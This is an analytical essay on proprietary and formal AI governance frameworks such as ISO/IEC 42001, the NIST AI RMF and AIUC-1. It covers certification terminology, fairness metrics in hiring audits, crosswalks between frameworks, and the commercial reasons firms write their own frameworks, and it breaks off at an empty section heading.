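# Proprietary AI governance frameworks and the quality of standards

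## Frameworks, standards, certificates and who checks them

An AI governance framework is a structured set of principles, risks or controls that an organisation can follow when it builds, buys or runs artificial intelligence. A control is a single safeguard or procedure, such as logging what an AI agent does. The usual public reference points are the AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Software vendors, consultancies, auditors and insurers have also written their own frameworks, and many of them sell related advice, software or inspections. Well before the question reached AI, people in information security and sustainable investment were arguing over whether competition between frameworks improves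 or weakens the rules.

### One buyer and three badges

Suppose a retailer is choosing among three suppliers of AI agents to answer its customers' questions. Intercom has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. According to its *Building trust through responsible AI*, the certificate followed an independent audit by Schellman, a firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). Ada has a certificate for AIUC-1, an insurer-backed scheme for AI agents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* (2025), this certification involves quarterly red teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its weak points, and a yearly review of operational, legal and technical controls. The third supplier, perhaps a seller of voice agents, has no certificate and offers a self-attestation to the NIST framework. SignalWire, which sells voice agents, describes self-attestation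 as "a public commitment" in which an organisation documents how it addresses AI risk.

These badges cover different things, though they look similar on the suppliers' websites. Intercom's certificate covers how a company manages AI, while Ada's covers a particular product. The self-attestation is a supplier's account of itself, which outsiders may not have checked. None of the badges shows which agent will give the retailer's customers fewer wrong answers, though Ada's testing probably comes closest.

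ISO and IEC wrote the standard behind Intercom's badge. Schellman, the assessor, audited Intercom against it, and ANAB, the accreditor, had already vouched for Schellman. The retailer is the relying party, meaning the buyer, insurer, regulator or member of the public who acts on a certificate without doing the check. For the most part, whoever is being checked pays the checker. Intercom pays Schellman for the audit, and Schellman pays ANAB for its accreditation. Anyone who wants to read the standard buys a copy. The retailer pays ISO, IEC, Schellman and ANAB only through the price of the product, and it has no contract with any of them. If the audit was careless, the loss therefore falls on the retailer, which neither chose the auditor nor set its terms.

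Self-attestation leaves only a rule-writer and a supplier. In *NIST SP AI 100-1 NIST AI Risk Management Framework Compliance Attestation*, Nash (2026) confirms the "alignment and compliance posture" of Akka Technologies, the software company that issued the document and where Nash is chief information security officer. Publishing this is legitimate, and a buyer can at least hold the company to it later, but the title could easily lead a hurried reader to think NIST was involved in the attestation.

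### What the words mean

A standard is a document that states requirements or guidance for repeated use, precisely enough that someone can compare conduct with it. *AI governance and standards* (2025), from the business association ICC, similarly describes standards as documents specifying requirements, guidelines or characteristics of a product, service, process or system. A framework need not be precise enough to audit. A formal standard is one that a recognised standards body has issued through a consensus procedure, as ISO and IEC did with ISO/IEC 42001. A document's title is a poor guide to its type, because many firms call an internal policy a "standard" and are free to do so.

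Assurance, the broadest term for checking, means examining a system or an organisation and reporting the result so that others can rely on it. Certification is narrower and means that a third party states in writing that specified requirements are met. Accreditation means that a recognised body confirms that a certifier or tester is competent and impartial.

Companies confuse these terms in public. Workday (2025), which sells personnel and finance software, announced that it had "achieved ISO 42001 accreditation". On the definitions above, Workday had obtained certification, and any accreditation belonged to its assessor. A buyer who takes the word literally may think that an official body has examined Workday's AI, when that body examines the auditor. Companies use "attestation" even more loosely. Workday's announcement also covered an attestation of alignment with the NIST framework, which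 outside assessors had verified, whereas Akka produced its own attestation to the same framework.

Some registries separate self-assessment from third-party assurance. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit association for cloud security, does this in its *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*, where self-assessment of AI services is Level 1 and third-party assurance is Level 2. One supplier can have both. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Maven AGI Inc* covers another seller of customer-service agents, and includes a yes-or-no questionnaire that Maven filled in about itself and a Level 2 entry based on ISO/IEC 42001. Readers need to know what the levels mean to see that the two entries carry different weight.

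### Doing the work and getting the result

Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, distinguishes process-based standards, which prescribe procedures, from outcome-based or performance-based standards, which set targets a system must meet. A requirement to carry out a human rights impact assessment is process-based. An assessor can verify it by asking for the file, but the file may be complete even if the system treats people badly.

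Hiring software provides an example of the other kind. *Understanding Your Assessment*, by pymetrics, describes the annual audit of its hiring test that an outside firm, BABL AI, carries out under New York City's Local Law 144. The audit uses an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If the tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. pymetrics treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of potential bias, a threshold that comes from an older rule of thumb in US employment practice. The law requires employers to have the audit done and publish the results, but it sets no minimum ratio, so 0.8 becomes a performance requirement only when a buyer or certifier insists on it.

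A number can also be hard to interpret. Whippy, which sells an AI recruiter, advertises a fairness score of 0.98 out of 1.0 from the private auditor Warden AI. Readers can't compare that score with pymetrics' ratios unless they know how Warden calculates it.

Test methods lie between procedure and target. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes the steps from a law to a certificate, using fairness as the example. A law requires AI to be fair, a standard defines what fairness requires, an assessment procedure sets out how to examine it, tools and metrics measure it, and certification reports the outcome. Laws such as the EU AI Act often do not specify methods and benchmarks, so assessors reach inconsistent results. Formal standards have begun to fill this gap. ISO/IEC TS 4213, for instance, specifies ways to assess how well a machine-learning system sorts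 things into classes. But a method for measuring accuracy does not establish how much accuracy is enough, and Schiff observes that the ISO/IEC reports on robustness and bias also tend not to set numerical thresholds.

### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is free to read and voluntary to use. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists the traits NIST expects of a trustworthy AI system: it should be valid, reliable, safe, secure, accountable, transparent, explainable, privacy-enhanced and fair, with harmful bias managed. The practical part of the framework has four functions: an organisation settles who is accountable for decisions about AI ("govern"), works out where a system could cause harm ("map"), assesses and tracks that harm ("measure"), and decides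 what to do about it ("manage"). NIST does not certify anyone against the framework, so the reliability of a compliance claim depends on how much the person making it has chosen to check.

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, contains requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation directs and keeps improving its AI work. According to *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page by 365agents, a certified seller of voice agents, the annex that interests security reviewers most has 38 controls in nine categories. These include AI policies, internal accountability, impact assessment, data, the system life cycle, and relations with customers and outside suppliers. Casovan's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* distinguishes ISO/IEC 42001, which sets objectives for an organisation, from other standards that set targets for the AI system itself. The difference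 matters to buyers because two companies can both hold the certificate and sell products of quite different quality. Intercom announced that certification shows its practices "meet the highest standards of AI governance", which is more than a management-system certificate can show.

The NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 overlap a good deal, and organisations often use both. Companies seeking the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate frequently take their risk assessment method from NIST, according to *NIST AI RMF*, a page from the software-architecture project arc42. NIST also publishes a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of the other.

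### How proprietary is proprietary?

A framework is proprietary if one firm or a closed group controls its text, its revision or its use in certification. A firm or group may control some of these and not others, so it is more useful to treat being proprietary as a matter of degree. The answers to five questions show how proprietary a framework is. The table runs roughly from the most closed to the most open, and its entries for private frameworks describe the usual arrangement, though individual firms differ.

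| Framework | Who owns the text? | Who may change it? | Who appoints assessors? | Free to read? | Who earns from its use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A consultancy's "trusted AI" method | The firm | The firm | The firm, from its own staff | In summary | The firm, through fees |
| An AI developer's own safety framework | The developer | The developer | The developer, if it invites any | Usually | The developer, indirectly, through trust |
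| A cloud vendor's framework | The vendor | The vendor | Often nobody; customers assess themselves | Usually | The vendor, indirectly, through sales |
| An insurer-backed standard (AIUC-1) | The company behind it | That company, with a consortium | That company | Yes | The company, its auditors and insurers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | National standards bodies, by consensus | Clients choose a certifier; accreditors vet certifiers | No | ISO, IEC and national bodies from sales; certifiers from audits |
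| The NIST framework | The US government | NIST | Nobody | Yes | Advisers and assessors, but not NIST |

In a safety framework, a developer of very capable models states which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework is usually free to read, and the developer can rewrite it at any time. ISO/IEC 42001 costs money, but no single company can alter it, so a document's price is weak evidence of who controls it. Of the five questions, who may change the text and who appoints the assessors seem the most telling, because a firm that holds both powers can decide what counts as a pass and who gets one.

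Schiff groups Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard with Google's AI Principles under organisational frameworks and internal standards, separately from the documents that standards bodies produce. The word "standard" in a title therefore doesn't show that a standards body wrote the document. Microsoft's document belongs in the cloud vendor's row of the table.

AIUC-1 falls in the middle of the scale and is harder to judge. Intercom, which later obtained a certificate too, reports that the text changes every quarter and that a consortium with more than 50 founding members shapes it. Intercom also describes itself as a founding technical contributor, so it helps write the rules it is certified against. Formal standards have this problem too, since employees of technology companies sit on the committees that draft them, but a consensus procedure gives other members a formal way to object.

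*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion among AI policy specialists in which some participants called ISO processes relatively inaccessible to civil society and small organisations. Some also found fast-moving private standards opaque. These are anonymous remarks from one meeting, but they are a good reason not to assume that a formal process is open in practice.

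Frameworks from different parts of the scale can also be combined. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes how a supplier can add the association's AI Controls Matrix to an existing ISO/IEC 42001 or information-security audit. A single badge may then be based on a formal standard for the management system and a private association's list of controls for everything else.

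### How many there are

The large numbers cited in this field count different things. Schiff analysed 517 entries in the AI Standards Hub, a British database run by the Alan Turing Institute. ISO/IEC, the engineering association IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) each account for more than 50. Schiff points out that the number of separate standards is smaller because the Hub lists versions individually. IEEE 3302, for example, appears as V1, V1.1 and V1.2. The Hub also includes drafts, some so early that their details are missing, and entries only loosely connected to AI, such as one on communication networks for construction sites.

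Casovan reports 420 standards in a similar Canadian database and more than 500 in the Hub, with both totals including data, privacy and cybersecurity standards that already existed for other purposes. ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* has more than 870 items, but these include work still under development and technical publications that are not standards. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* lists the Hub as one of ITU's partners in that database, so adding the totals together would probably count many documents twice.

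*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites the largest figure, a dataset of more than 1,400 standards. The dataset covers only four bodies (ISO, IEEE, ITU and the European telecommunications institute ETSI) and includes "AI-related" standards, a category with no obvious boundary. The paper also cites a market map of more than 300 start-ups, which counts companies, not frameworks.

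Their remaining figure, over 600 "soft law" programmes, comes closest to including private rules. Soft law here means any programme that sets expectations governments cannot directly enforce. The researchers at Arizona State University who built the database found 634 such programmes. *Soft law 2.0* divides them into 344 recommendations or strategies, 158 sets of principles, 60 standards and only 16 certification or voluntary programmes, with the rest spread over codes of conduct, partnerships and moratoria. Gutierrez and Marchant report in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* that the public sector created 36 per cent of the programmes and that about 30 per cent publicly mention any means of enforcement or implementation. The database stops at the end of 2019, before the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 existed.

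A large total is not in itself a sign of disorder. Schiff cites a 2010 count of more than 250 technical standards in the design of a single laptop. However, none of these collections is a complete list of proprietary frameworks. The standards databases cover the output of standards bodies, which would not normally include a consultancy's method or a vendor's control list, and the soft-law database is too old to include recent proprietary frameworks. A full count may be impossible because some consultancies show their working methods only to clients.

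## What makes a governance standard good, and what counts as convergence

Counting frameworks doesn't show whether any are good, or whether they differ in ways that matter to a buyer. People who argue about competition between frameworks often use "better" and "converging" to mean different things, so both words need definitions.

### Five tests of quality

A good governance standard should meet five criteria. Following it should reduce harm. Two competent assessors who examine the same system or company should reach the same verdict. Passing should distinguish good performers from bad ones. The text should keep up with the technology, and the people affected should have had a say in the rules. A standard can meet one criterion and fail another, so anyone who claims that competition improves standards should specify which criterion they mean.

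Harm reduction matters most and is the hardest to show. A researcher would have to compare what happens to people when companies follow a standard with what happens when similar companies don't. Schiff argues that without enforcement or auditing, it is hard to tell which standards reduce bias or prevent harm. Most arguments about quality therefore rely on the other tests, which are easier to apply.

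New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, shows how assessors can agree and still miss a harm. Its annual audit centres on the impact ratio, which is simple arithmetic, so two auditors with the same data should get the same number. But *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audit covers only one kind of bias, disparate impact (a gap in outcomes between groups, whatever the employer intended), and only by race and gender. A tool that screens out disabled applicants could still score perfectly on the audit.

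Agreement is harder to reach when someone has to judge whether an employer has complied. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency that enforces Local Law 144. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the agency had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found 17 potential ones. The difference may be due more to the reviewers than to the rule. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the audit called the agency's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its compliance reviews as inaccurate.

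ISO/IEC 42001's consensus procedure gives it a better claim than most private frameworks to reflect a range of views. The standard does not impose prescriptive requirements, and IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* calls it "light on detail". Vanta's *ISO 42001 requirements* explains that the number of controls a company adopts depends on its context and risks. Certified companies may therefore have different controls, and competent assessors could disagree about whether a company has done enough.

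Some of the tests conflict. If a standard is so easy that every company passes, assessors will agree perfectly, but the certificate won't distinguish one company from another. Speed and participation also conflict. Schiff notes that standards bodies often spend several years on proposals, reviews and ballots, partly to hear from many groups, while AI developers release new designs within months. A private scheme such as AIUC-1 can move faster because fewer people have to agree. But a slow process doesn't guarantee that everyone is heard, given the complaints about access to ISO's processes.

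### Four levels of convergence

Frameworks converge in wording when they use the same text or terms, and in controls when they require the same safeguards. They converge in measurement when assessors use the same metric, kind of data and threshold. They converge in practice when the organisations following them do the same things.

Standards can converge completely in wording. On 13 March 2026 CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard without changing the text. The European edition, formally titled *Information technology* (ISO/IEC, 2023), required standards bodies in 34 countries to adopt it by September 2026 and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Certifiers in Portugal and Norway now work from the same document, but it lets each organisation decide how to apply the requirements in light of its own risks, so controls may still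 differ between companies.

Frameworks can use the same word for different controls, and transparency is a good example. Schiff lists several things it can mean: documenting where the training data came from, publishing audit reports, explaining a model in detail, or telling users that they are dealing with AI. Two frameworks can both require transparency even if one calls for a published audit and the other only for a notice in a chat window.

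Practice can also differ where the measurement is fixed. Local Law 144 prescribes one ratio for all employers, yet the Comptroller's findings suggest that many were not complying with the law. Conversely, companies under different frameworks could end up keeping the same records if they all bought the same monitoring software.

### One hiring tool, two verdicts

*AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam et al., 2026) observes that no definition of fairness is universally correct, and names disparate impact and equalized odds as two metrics a developer might report. Suppose two frameworks both require a hiring tool to be fair to men and women. One measures disparate impact and fails any tool with an impact ratio below 0.8. The other uses equalized odds, which requires the tool to select qualified men and women at the same rate, and unqualified men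 and women at the same rate.

The tool in this invented example selects 75 per cent of qualified applicants and 10 per cent of unqualified ones, whatever their sex.

| Group | Qualified | Qualified and selected | Unqualified | Unqualified and selected | Total selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 60 | 45 | 40 | 4 | 49 |
| 100 women | 40 | 30 | 60 | 6 | 36 |

The tool satisfies equalized odds exactly, but it fails under the other framework because its impact ratio is 36/49, or about 0.73. A tool that selected 40 of the 60 qualified men and all 40 qualified women would pass under that framework, with an impact ratio of 1, but it would fail equalized odds because qualified women would be more likely to be selected than qualified men.

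Better engineering can't remove the conflict between the two metrics. Let *q* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the selection rate for qualified applicants and *f* the rate for unqualified ones. The group's overall selection rate is then *qt* + (1 − *q*)*f*. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *q* differs, the overall rates can match only when *t* equals *f*, which means the tool selects qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate. With a threshold of 0.8, a tool can sometimes satisfy both metrics, but this gets harder as the difference in *q* grows. Neither metric is clearly the right one. Equalized odds depends on knowing who is qualified, and if that information comes from past managers' ratings, it may reflect their prejudices.

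Frameworks can disagree even when they share a metric. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, the New York audit calculates ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. A framework that checked sex and race only separately could pass a tool that disadvantages Black women in particular. ESG rating agencies also often disagree about the same company, even when they score it under the same broad headings.

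### How 154 requirements became 12 controls

A crosswalk is the usual way to find out how much frameworks have in common. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) presents an unusually detailed crosswalk of ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act for transport systems in which vehicles, roadside equipment and cloud services each run part of the AI.

Butt and colleagues first split the three documents into single requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 supplied 55, from the 38 controls in its annex and 17 clauses in the main text. The AI Act has about 45 duties for high-risk systems, and they dropped eight that concern outside bodies or official procedures, which left 37. The NIST framework has 72 subcategories, and they dropped ten on organisational profiling and engaging stakeholders, which left 62. The total was 154, but they had removed some of the material least likely to match before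 they began matching.

Next they labelled each requirement by subject, type of duty, evidence needed, responsible role, part of the transport system and stage of the life cycle. They then put three questions to each candidate pair:

- Do both requirements call for the same action on the same thing? If not, they stay separate.
- Would one document satisfy an assessor who asked about either? If not, the two can still merge, but the merged control needs more than one document.
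- Would everything that satisfies one requirement also satisfy the other? If so, the merged control takes the stricter version. If each covers something the other lacks, the control demands both.

The twelve requirements on datasets illustrate the method. Four came from ISO/IEC 42001, five from the AI Act and three from NIST. Checking that data are complete and representative is a different action from examining them for unfair bias, so the group was split into two controls. The AI Act set the level for data quality because it describes the practice in detail, while ISO/IEC 42001 requires data management without prescribing its content. The Act's provision permitting developers to process sensitive personal data to detect bias, under conditions, could not be merged because neither of the other documents has a similar one.

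In the last step, Butt and colleagues attached evidence to each control. They estimate that 20 shared documents could replace the 37 that a company would produce if it handled the three frameworks separately, a cut of 45.9 per cent. Risk management requirements merged most readily, with 53 becoming two controls. Human oversight requirements were harder to merge. The AI Act specifies how people must be able to intervene in a system, while ISO/IEC 42001 requires documented management of human oversight. Satisfying either one does not satisfy the other, so the merged controls contain both.

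The number 12 depends heavily on the merging rule. Butt and colleagues got 8 controls when they merged everything on the same subject, regardless of the required action, and 36 when they merged only within each framework. They could not distinguish the 8-control version from the 12-control version using their own structural measures, and preferred 12 because it keeps apart activities that happen at different stages of a system's life. The drop from 154 to 12 is therefore poor evidence of how alike the frameworks are.

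The validation was internal. Software followed every link between a requirement, a control and a document, and found none broken. It also ran the crosswalk on four invented deployments, from a busy city junction to a rural one. No independent expert checked the matches, which Butt and colleagues acknowledge. They plan to have two practitioners separately label a sample of 30 requirements, and to measure how far the two agree.

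An outside check might have caught some errors. The crosswalk cites sections A.12 to A.18 of the ISO/IEC 42001 annex, but Vanta's list of the annex's control areas runs only from A.2 to A.10. The crosswalk also matches robustness and security to A.10, which according to Vanta deals with third parties and customers. The software found no broken links because it compared the crosswalk with its own catalogue, so it could not detect that the catalogue differed from the standard.

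### A reconciliation that keeps the verdicts apart

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares the same three documents for organisations in general. It finds real agreement on five points: governance should continue through a system's life, risk management should organise the work, companies should document what they do, people should oversee the system and answer for it, and suppliers need attention. Like Butt and colleagues, Dhiman sorts the requirements into eight domains, but divides them differently. Dhiman includes a domain for accountability, which Butt and colleagues don't have, and combines documentation with transparency, where they keep documentation separate.

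The two studies also handle disagreement between frameworks differently. Butt and colleagues usually adopt the strictest requirement that a company can carry out, which gives engineers a single target. Dhiman records each framework's risk assessment separately. For example, the AI Act treats a credit-scoring system as high-risk because the law lists credit assessment as a high-risk use, whereas a company following NIST would measure the risk in context and might find that little risk remains. Both assessments can be correct, since the first concerns legal duties and the second concerns the likelihood and severity of harm. Dhiman also warns against treating an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof of compliance with the Act.

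Dhiman's scheme is conceptual, with two worked examples and no field test. It is more current than the crosswalk by Butt and colleagues, which still uses August 2026 as the start date for the Act's high-risk duties. Dhiman records the later amendment that moved them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Crosswalks need maintenance too, because a change in any source document can make them wrong.

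### Does a match mean the differences are cosmetic?

When frameworks map onto each other, some of the remaining differences are surely cosmetic. All 12 of the merged controls draw on all three documents, and by Butt and colleagues' count, 80 per cent of the shared evidence documents serve all three when vehicles, roadside equipment and cloud services are all present. If one risk register would satisfy three assessors, a company gains little by writing it three times under different headings.

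A match can mean very little. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) sets out NIST's method for mapping cybersecurity and privacy documents. It explains that a plain crosswalk records only that two items are related, not whether they are equivalent, whether they overlap, or whether one is a precondition for the other.

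Their more exact method borrows from set theory. The person doing the mapping first chooses whether to compare the two items by their wording, their meaning or the results of carrying them out. They then record whether one item equals the other, contains it, falls within it, partly overlaps with it or has no relationship to it. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, has published a mapping of ISO/IEC 42001 in this style. Clause 4.1, on understanding the organisation and its context, partly overlaps with several of the catalogue's controls, meaning that each side contains something the other lacks. A plain crosswalk would show the same tick for these partial overlaps as for a perfect match.

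A tick in a crosswalk can hide differences in how much detail two documentation requirements demand. ISO/IEC 42001 requires "documented information" in general terms, while the AI Act lists the contents, including training methods, datasets, evaluation procedures and design choices. A company that meets the Act's requirement has probably met the ISO one, but the reverse doesn't follow. The crosswalk by Butt and colleagues handles this correctly by making the Act's list the minimum. A supplier could still misread the crosswalk and assume that its ISO documentation satisfies the Act.

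Indirect matches are even weaker evidence. If a vendor's framework and a consultancy's framework each overlap with the same NIST item, they may overlap with different parts of it and share nothing. Regulators and buyers who use crosswalks to accept one framework in place of another therefore need to know the direction of each match, how strict each matched requirement is and what evidence it requires. Crosswalks are useful for finding duplicated work, but they are poor evidence that two frameworks are equivalent.

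### Converging on a bad rule

Suppose every framework for hiring tools adopted New York's audit as its whole fairness requirement. The frameworks would share the same wording, control and metric, and employers' practices might converge too. Assessors would mostly agree, and buyers could compare any two tools. But nobody would be checking for discrimination by age or disability, and a tool that screened out disabled applicants would pass everywhere. While frameworks differ, one that tests for disability discrimination may fail the tool and lead somebody to ask why, and full convergence would remove that warning.

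Schiff gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Organisations that face many overlapping standards may choose the simplest, the most popular or the one with the most legal force, which is not necessarily the best. Schiff bases this argument on incentives and does not measure how often it happens. Frameworks could equally converge on a good rule because people had seen it work. Evidence that frameworks are becoming more alike therefore does not show whether the rule they share is good, and someone still has to apply the five tests to it.

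## Why vendors and consultants write their own frameworks

Vendors and consultancies keep paying their staff to write their own AI governance frameworks, even though the NIST framework is free and anyone can buy ISO/IEC 42001. There are at least seven explanations, and several can be true of the same firm. Buyers have good reason to care which ones apply, because some would lead a firm to write a near-copy of existing documents, while others would lead it to cover something new.

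### What three firms borrowed and what they added

KPMG, one of the Big Four accounting networks, has a "Trusted AI" framework with ten pillars. *Deploying trustworthy AI*, KPMG's guide to risks and controls, is organized by those pillars and lists ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act among its starting points. Eight of the pillars match traits NIST lists for trustworthy AI, and the other two are data integrity and sustainability.

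KPMG argues that existing frameworks identify the risks and that its guide adds the controls. Some of these are concrete, such as setting thresholds for a system's performance and repairing the system if it crosses one. KPMG also recommends that companies keep their AI documentation for ten years after launch, unless the applicable law sets another period. The EU AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to keep documents for ten years, so KPMG has taken a duty from one law and recommended it to companies in general.

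Databricks sells a platform on which companies store data and build AI. Its AI Governance Framework (Databricks, 2025) has five pillars, covering organisation, law, ethics, infrastructure and security. Its references include the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act, Singapore's model framework and ISO/IEC 38507, a standard on how boards should oversee AI. Wells and Arikapudi, in *Introducing the Databricks AI Governance Framework*, count 43 "key considerations" across the pillars. Much of what Databricks adds is advice on who does what, such as whether one central body or each department should govern AI. The framework also suggests eight internal standards that a company could write, on subjects from bias to data retention, so one framework can lead to many more documents.

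In September 2026, Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, added AIUC-1, the insurer-backed scheme for AI agents, to its platform. Here the borrowed text is itself private, and another company controls it. Credo AI supplies the tools around it, including a register of AI systems, approval workflows, risk scores and audit trails.

### A free document that sells something else

A free governance framework and the products and services that support it are complements, meaning that companies that take one are more likely to want the other. A company that adopts a framework soon needs someone to implement it, software to run it or an auditor to check the result, and the framework's publisher is well placed to sell all of these.

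KPMG's services fit this explanation closely. Inside Public Accounting's *KPMG Launches AI Trust Services* (2025) describes a suite of paid services built on the Trusted AI framework and ServiceNow software. KPMG's *Technology enabled AI Governance* (2025) offers the same framework inside OneTrust software. The software companies get ready-made content, and KPMG gets the work of fitting it to each client. KPMG also sells AI assurance, which it aligns with the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. The OneTrust brochure warns that KPMG may not be permitted to provide some of the services to companies it audits. Independence rules exist to stop auditors depending on clients for other income, so the warning shows that the framework supports a commercial service.

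Databricks promotes its products within its framework, in boxes headed "How Databricks can help" that appear in several chapters. The box in the chapter on identifying risks recommends the audit logs in Unity Catalog, a Databricks product. A box in the infrastructure chapter advertises a query engine with up to 12 times better price for performance, which has little to do with governing AI. Databricks also thanks two product marketing managers for their contributions. Some of the content could discourage sales, since the framework lists dependence on outside AI vendors as an operational risk, but another box presents the company's support for several cloud providers as a way to avoid lock-in.

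The complement explanation would look weaker if a consultancy sold its AI advisory business but kept paying to revise its framework, or if companies that adopted a framework bought no more from the firm that wrote it than similar companies that hadn't adopted it. Firms have the sales data to make the second comparison but rarely publish it.

The explanation is also incomplete, because a firm with services to sell needs a framework but can use someone else's. Credo AI sells software around AIUC-1, and KPMG could have sold advice on the NIST framework under NIST's name. There must be another reason so many firms want a framework with their own name on it.

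### A name that buyers can recognise

A named framework gives buyers something to look at when they can't easily see how well a consultancy understands AI governance or how carefully a vendor practises it. Economists call this kind of visible stand-in for a hidden quality a signal, and it is informative only if weak firms find it harder to send than strong ones do. An outside audit can meet that condition, because a badly run company has more to fix before it passes. A self-written framework mostly doesn't, because writing one takes about the same effort whether or not the firm follows it, although a detailed framework does show that somebody there knows the subject.

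Schiff describes a related problem with voluntary standards. When companies can claim to follow a standard and change very little, those that take the work seriously struggle to set themselves apart. Firms therefore rely on other organizations for credibility. Databricks names reviewers at Netflix, Meta, Capital One and Schellman, the audit firm that certified Intercom. KPMG Singapore cites governments and standards bodies, saying in TechNode Global that its Trusted AI Assurance framework "complies with" the EU AI Act, the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and Singapore's model framework. That claim is odd because the AI Act places duties on companies and their systems, and a client that follows KPMG's method still has to meet those duties itself.

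The signalling explanation would be wrong if purchasing teams chose the same suppliers whether or not bidders had a named framework. Consultancies that show their methods only to clients are a partial counterexample, because a hidden method can't impress the public, though it may still impress a buyer during a bid. Testing the explanation properly would require records of bids won and lost, and a way to separate the framework's effect from that of the firm's reputation.

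### Getting ahead of the regulator

Firms may also hope that a respectable voluntary framework will make lawmakers less inclined to impose a strict one. Schiff writes that companies eager to forestall heavy-handed rules, or to protect a competitive advantage, have raced to produce frameworks that look robust but are friendly to business. Firms may also want to influence any rules that are made. Legislators usually leave the details to others. Schiff cites a study of major US laws from 1947 to 2016, which found that more than 99 per cent delegated meaningful responsibility to agencies. An agency working out those details may well start from an existing text.

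The firms' own pages offer only weak evidence that they write frameworks to head off laws. Wells and Arikapudi mention that Databricks engages with government and industry to promote innovation and advocate for safe and trustworthy AI. Nearly every large technology company takes an interest in policy, so this doesn't show that Databricks wrote its framework for that reason.

The explanation that firms write frameworks to prevent regulation is even weaker for consultancies, because strict rules bring them clients. KPMG's guide draws on the AI Act, and a document that helps companies follow a law can't have been meant to prevent it. The strongest evidence against the explanation would be firms that kept writing frameworks at the same rate where lawmakers had no plans to act or had already settled the rules. The explanation probably fits AI developers better, because they have more to lose from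 regulation than consultancies do.

### Copying, with something new on top

DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 article, ask why organisations in the same field grow alike even as they try to change. They call this isomorphism and describe three forms. In the coercive form, an organisation conforms to please someone it depends on. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* gives the example of the New York television station WNET, which relied on government money and was under pressure not to upset its critics in Washington. In the mimetic form, organisations that are unsure what to do copy their competitors. In the normative form, people with the same professional training carry the same ideas from one employer to the next.

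AI governance involves plenty of uncertainty and the frameworks look alike, which is consistent with mimetic copying, where firms facing uncertainty imitate one another. For example, Databricks builds on transparency, accountability, fairness and security, and all four are among KPMG's pillars. But both firms also read the NIST framework, so the similarities could come from that shared source. To show that firms copy one another, a researcher would need to find a feature that one firm invented and its rivals then adopted, and rule out a public framework as the common source. If frameworks grew less alike as the rules became more uncertain, that would count against mimetic copying.

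Isomorphism explains why the frameworks resemble each other, but not why each firm presents its own as new. Abrahamson argues in *Management Fashion* (1996) that managers have to appear rational and up to date, so they need a steady supply of techniques that look efficient and better than the last ones. Consultancies, business schools, the business press and management gurus compete to provide them. They try to anticipate what managers will want, choose a technique and spread a persuasive case for it before their rivals do. KPMG calls its guide the first of its kind, and Credo AI calls AIUC-1 the world's first standard for AI agents.

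Abrahamson's main example is the quality circle, a regular meeting in which workers discuss how to improve their product. He cites an estimate that 90 per cent of the Fortune 500 adopted quality circles in the early 1980s. The number of articles about them peaked in 1983 and had returned to its earlier level by 1986. A later survey found that more than 80 per cent of the Fortune 500 companies that adopted them in the 1980s had dropped them by 1987.

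If AI governance frameworks are a fashion, interest in them should rise and collapse in the same way, and companies should abandon them without finding out whether they worked. If companies still used and revised their frameworks long after the press had lost interest, that would be evidence against the theory. A collapse wouldn't prove it, though. Abrahamson points out that a technique can also lose popularity because a regulator withdraws a requirement to use it, or because the problem it solved goes away. He also thinks managers follow fashions partly to learn about techniques that might help with real problems, so a fashionable framework could still be useful.

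The theory is also less well tested than it may appear from the quality-circle figures. Abrahamson and Michigan write in *The interrelation between supply and demand in the market for management fashions* that most researchers have studied either the firms that promote techniques or the companies that use them. The few studies of both have reached different conclusions about whether supply and demand drive each other.

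### The gap that slow committees leave

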